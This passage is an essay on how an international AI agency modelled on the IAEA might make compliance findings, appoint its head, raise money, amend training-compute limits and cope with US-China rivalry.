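An AI agency's technical staff could decide whether a state has broken the rules, or a board of governments could. A treaty could also let each party decide for itself, as many arms control agreements do. The IAEA leaves the decision to the governments on its Board, which gives a finding political weight but has led to long delays and unequal treatment.

Delay would do more harm in AI. A company could finish training a forbidden model in much less time than the IAEA Board took to report Iran, and copies could then spread beyond anyone's control. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the technical body order a pause in a training run that shows worrying capabilities, subject to a veto by either council member.

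That veto is the weak point. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points to the nuclear case, where states with Security Council vetoes can protect themselves and their allies, and recommends that AI bodies include rules to stop powerful members from shielding themselves. The simplest such rule would bar a state from voting on its own case. In a council of two, however, the United States and China would each judge the other, and neither would accept that. The rule would require a larger board, with enough members outside both camps to make a finding credible.

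A board could also set deadlines. Inspectors might have the power to pause a run for 30 days, after which the board would have to vote either to extend the pause or to let it lapse. Governments would then have to take a public position and could not postpone the matter from meeting to meeting.

### The head of the agency

Scher and colleagues would give the Director-General a four-year term, renewable once. The council could recall the Director-General only if both the United States and China agreed, which offers some protection during a term. But reappointment would also need both governments' agreement, so either could block a second term. A single term of six or seven years would remove the pressure to keep both governments satisfied.

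The IAEA's current Director General has campaigned for another post while in office. An AI agency could bar its head from running for other international jobs during the term, and require a head who runs anyway to take a leave of absence.

Governments may insist on tighter control over the head of an AI agency than they have over the IAEA's, because the job would carry more power. The IAEA's Director General cannot impose new obligations on members. The draft treaty would let the AI agency's Director-General change the limits on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

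Forethought's plan would contract one or more companies to develop AGI but names no head for the project itself. The companies' executives would know far more about the work than the board. A project like this needs a chief with a technical staff who can check what the companies report.

### Money

An AI agency could charge all its members, only the leading powers, or the companies it inspects. It could also raise money through investment, like Intelsat. The IAEA's cash shortages show the danger of relying on two large payers. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would increase that danger, because the United States and China would at first pay the whole regular budget, and either could leave the agency short of money by withholding payment, without needing a vote.

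The IAEA had no rich industry to tax in 1957, whereas AI companies already spend huge sums on chips. A small fee on each large chip order or training run could pay for inspectors, and the revenue would grow with their workload. But the fee would also give the agency a financial interest in more AI development, which is a serious flaw when the agency may have to slow it down. A reserve covering a full year of inspections would be a better first protection, and fees could supplement it.

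### Changing the rules

The IAEA still cannot enlarge its Board because too few members have ratified a 1999 amendment. An AI treaty could put its main duties in the text and its technical limits in annexes that the board can amend. The draft by Scher and colleagues works roughly this way, since its technical body can propose new limits and its council can adopt them without a new treaty.

Forethought adds an expiry date. Members would have to replace its interim treaty within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expiry date forces states to reconsider seats and votes even if the current holders like them. It also gives a powerful member a chance to demand more in return for staying.

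Slow ratification has protected IAEA members from duties they never accepted, and some states would refuse to join an AI agency without the same protection. But a limit on training could become useless while parliaments debated it. The two detailed plans already disagree on the right number. Forethought would require permission only for training above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban it outright. A sensible compromise would let the board tighten a limit for a fixed period but require ratification for any new kind of duty.

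### The case against a nuclear model

Sceptics doubt that better voting rules would help, because they think AI differs too much from nuclear technology. Private firms lead AI development, and most of the leading firms are in two rival countries. Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in their 2025 dataset.

Private ownership is the easiest of these problems to solve. The IAEA inspects privately owned plants under agreements that require the government to provide access. Large AI firms may resist more effectively than nuclear operators, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that industry could capture the regulator. But a government that wanted inspections could legally require firms to allow them.

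Measurement would be harder for an AI agency than it is for the IAEA. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, while AI capabilities have no equivalent. If an agency copied the IAEA's organs without solving this problem, its board would have little reliable evidence on which to base its judgements.

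Supporters reply that inspectors can count chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and few companies make them. The draft treaty would therefore require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A rough calculation shows how the limit would work. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the treaty bans training. They would reach 10²², the level that requires approval, in about two weeks. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily but would struggle to train a banned model.

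The weakness is that better methods get more out of the same chips. If researchers could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the four years would shrink to about five months. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall like that. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods too, but inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips. Controlling chips can only partly substitute for controlling uranium, and only if the agency can keep lowering its limits.

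Some critics conclude that AI will have no central agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an alternative, a "regime complex", in which several institutions with overlapping tasks share the work. The UN panel, WAICO and national regulators already look more like a regime complex than like the IAEA.

### Whether rivalry rules out an agency

Defenders of the model answer that the IAEA also began amid rivalry, between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that the first safeguards rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency became stronger later.

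This history shows that rivals can create an agency and that a weak agency can grow, but not that the rivals will let it restrain them. The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers kept their arsenals outside its control. The biggest difference is that an agency meant to limit the most advanced AI would have to begin with the United States and China, and no allocation of seats or voting rule would change that.

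The early IAEA also had time, with thirteen years between its founding and the NPT's entry into force. Governments in the 1950s had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, while *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that governments today have no comparable agreement on the risks of AI. The 2025 defence of the IAEA model rightly replies that the key states agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, but that belief can make each of them try to get ahead just as easily as cooperate.

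The United States and China would probably refuse to join a board that could close one of their laboratories by majority vote. The United States already rejects much weaker UN oversight. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that China promotes "cyber sovereignty", under which each state controls its own digital affairs. A council in which both countries hold a veto is therefore more plausible than a copy of the IAEA Board, although it would be much worse at judging its members.

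On a larger board, each side would try to recruit the uncommitted states. Blablová thinks WAICO may give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. But WAICO's 38 founders are too few to control an assembly. In an assembly of 193 states, if all voted, China would need 65 votes to block a two-thirds decision. Developing countries have often split at the IAEA, so the founders would not always vote together either.

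The United States and China would find it easier to cooperate against third parties, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. Both would gain from keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller rivals. A joint agency might therefore start by tracking chips in other countries and leave American and Chinese laboratories to inspect themselves. States outside the arrangement would object to the same inequality India complained of in 1956.

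These predictions could be wrong if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They and Forethought wrote their plans for a crisis in which that will might suddenly appear and negotiators would have little time to devise a voting rule.
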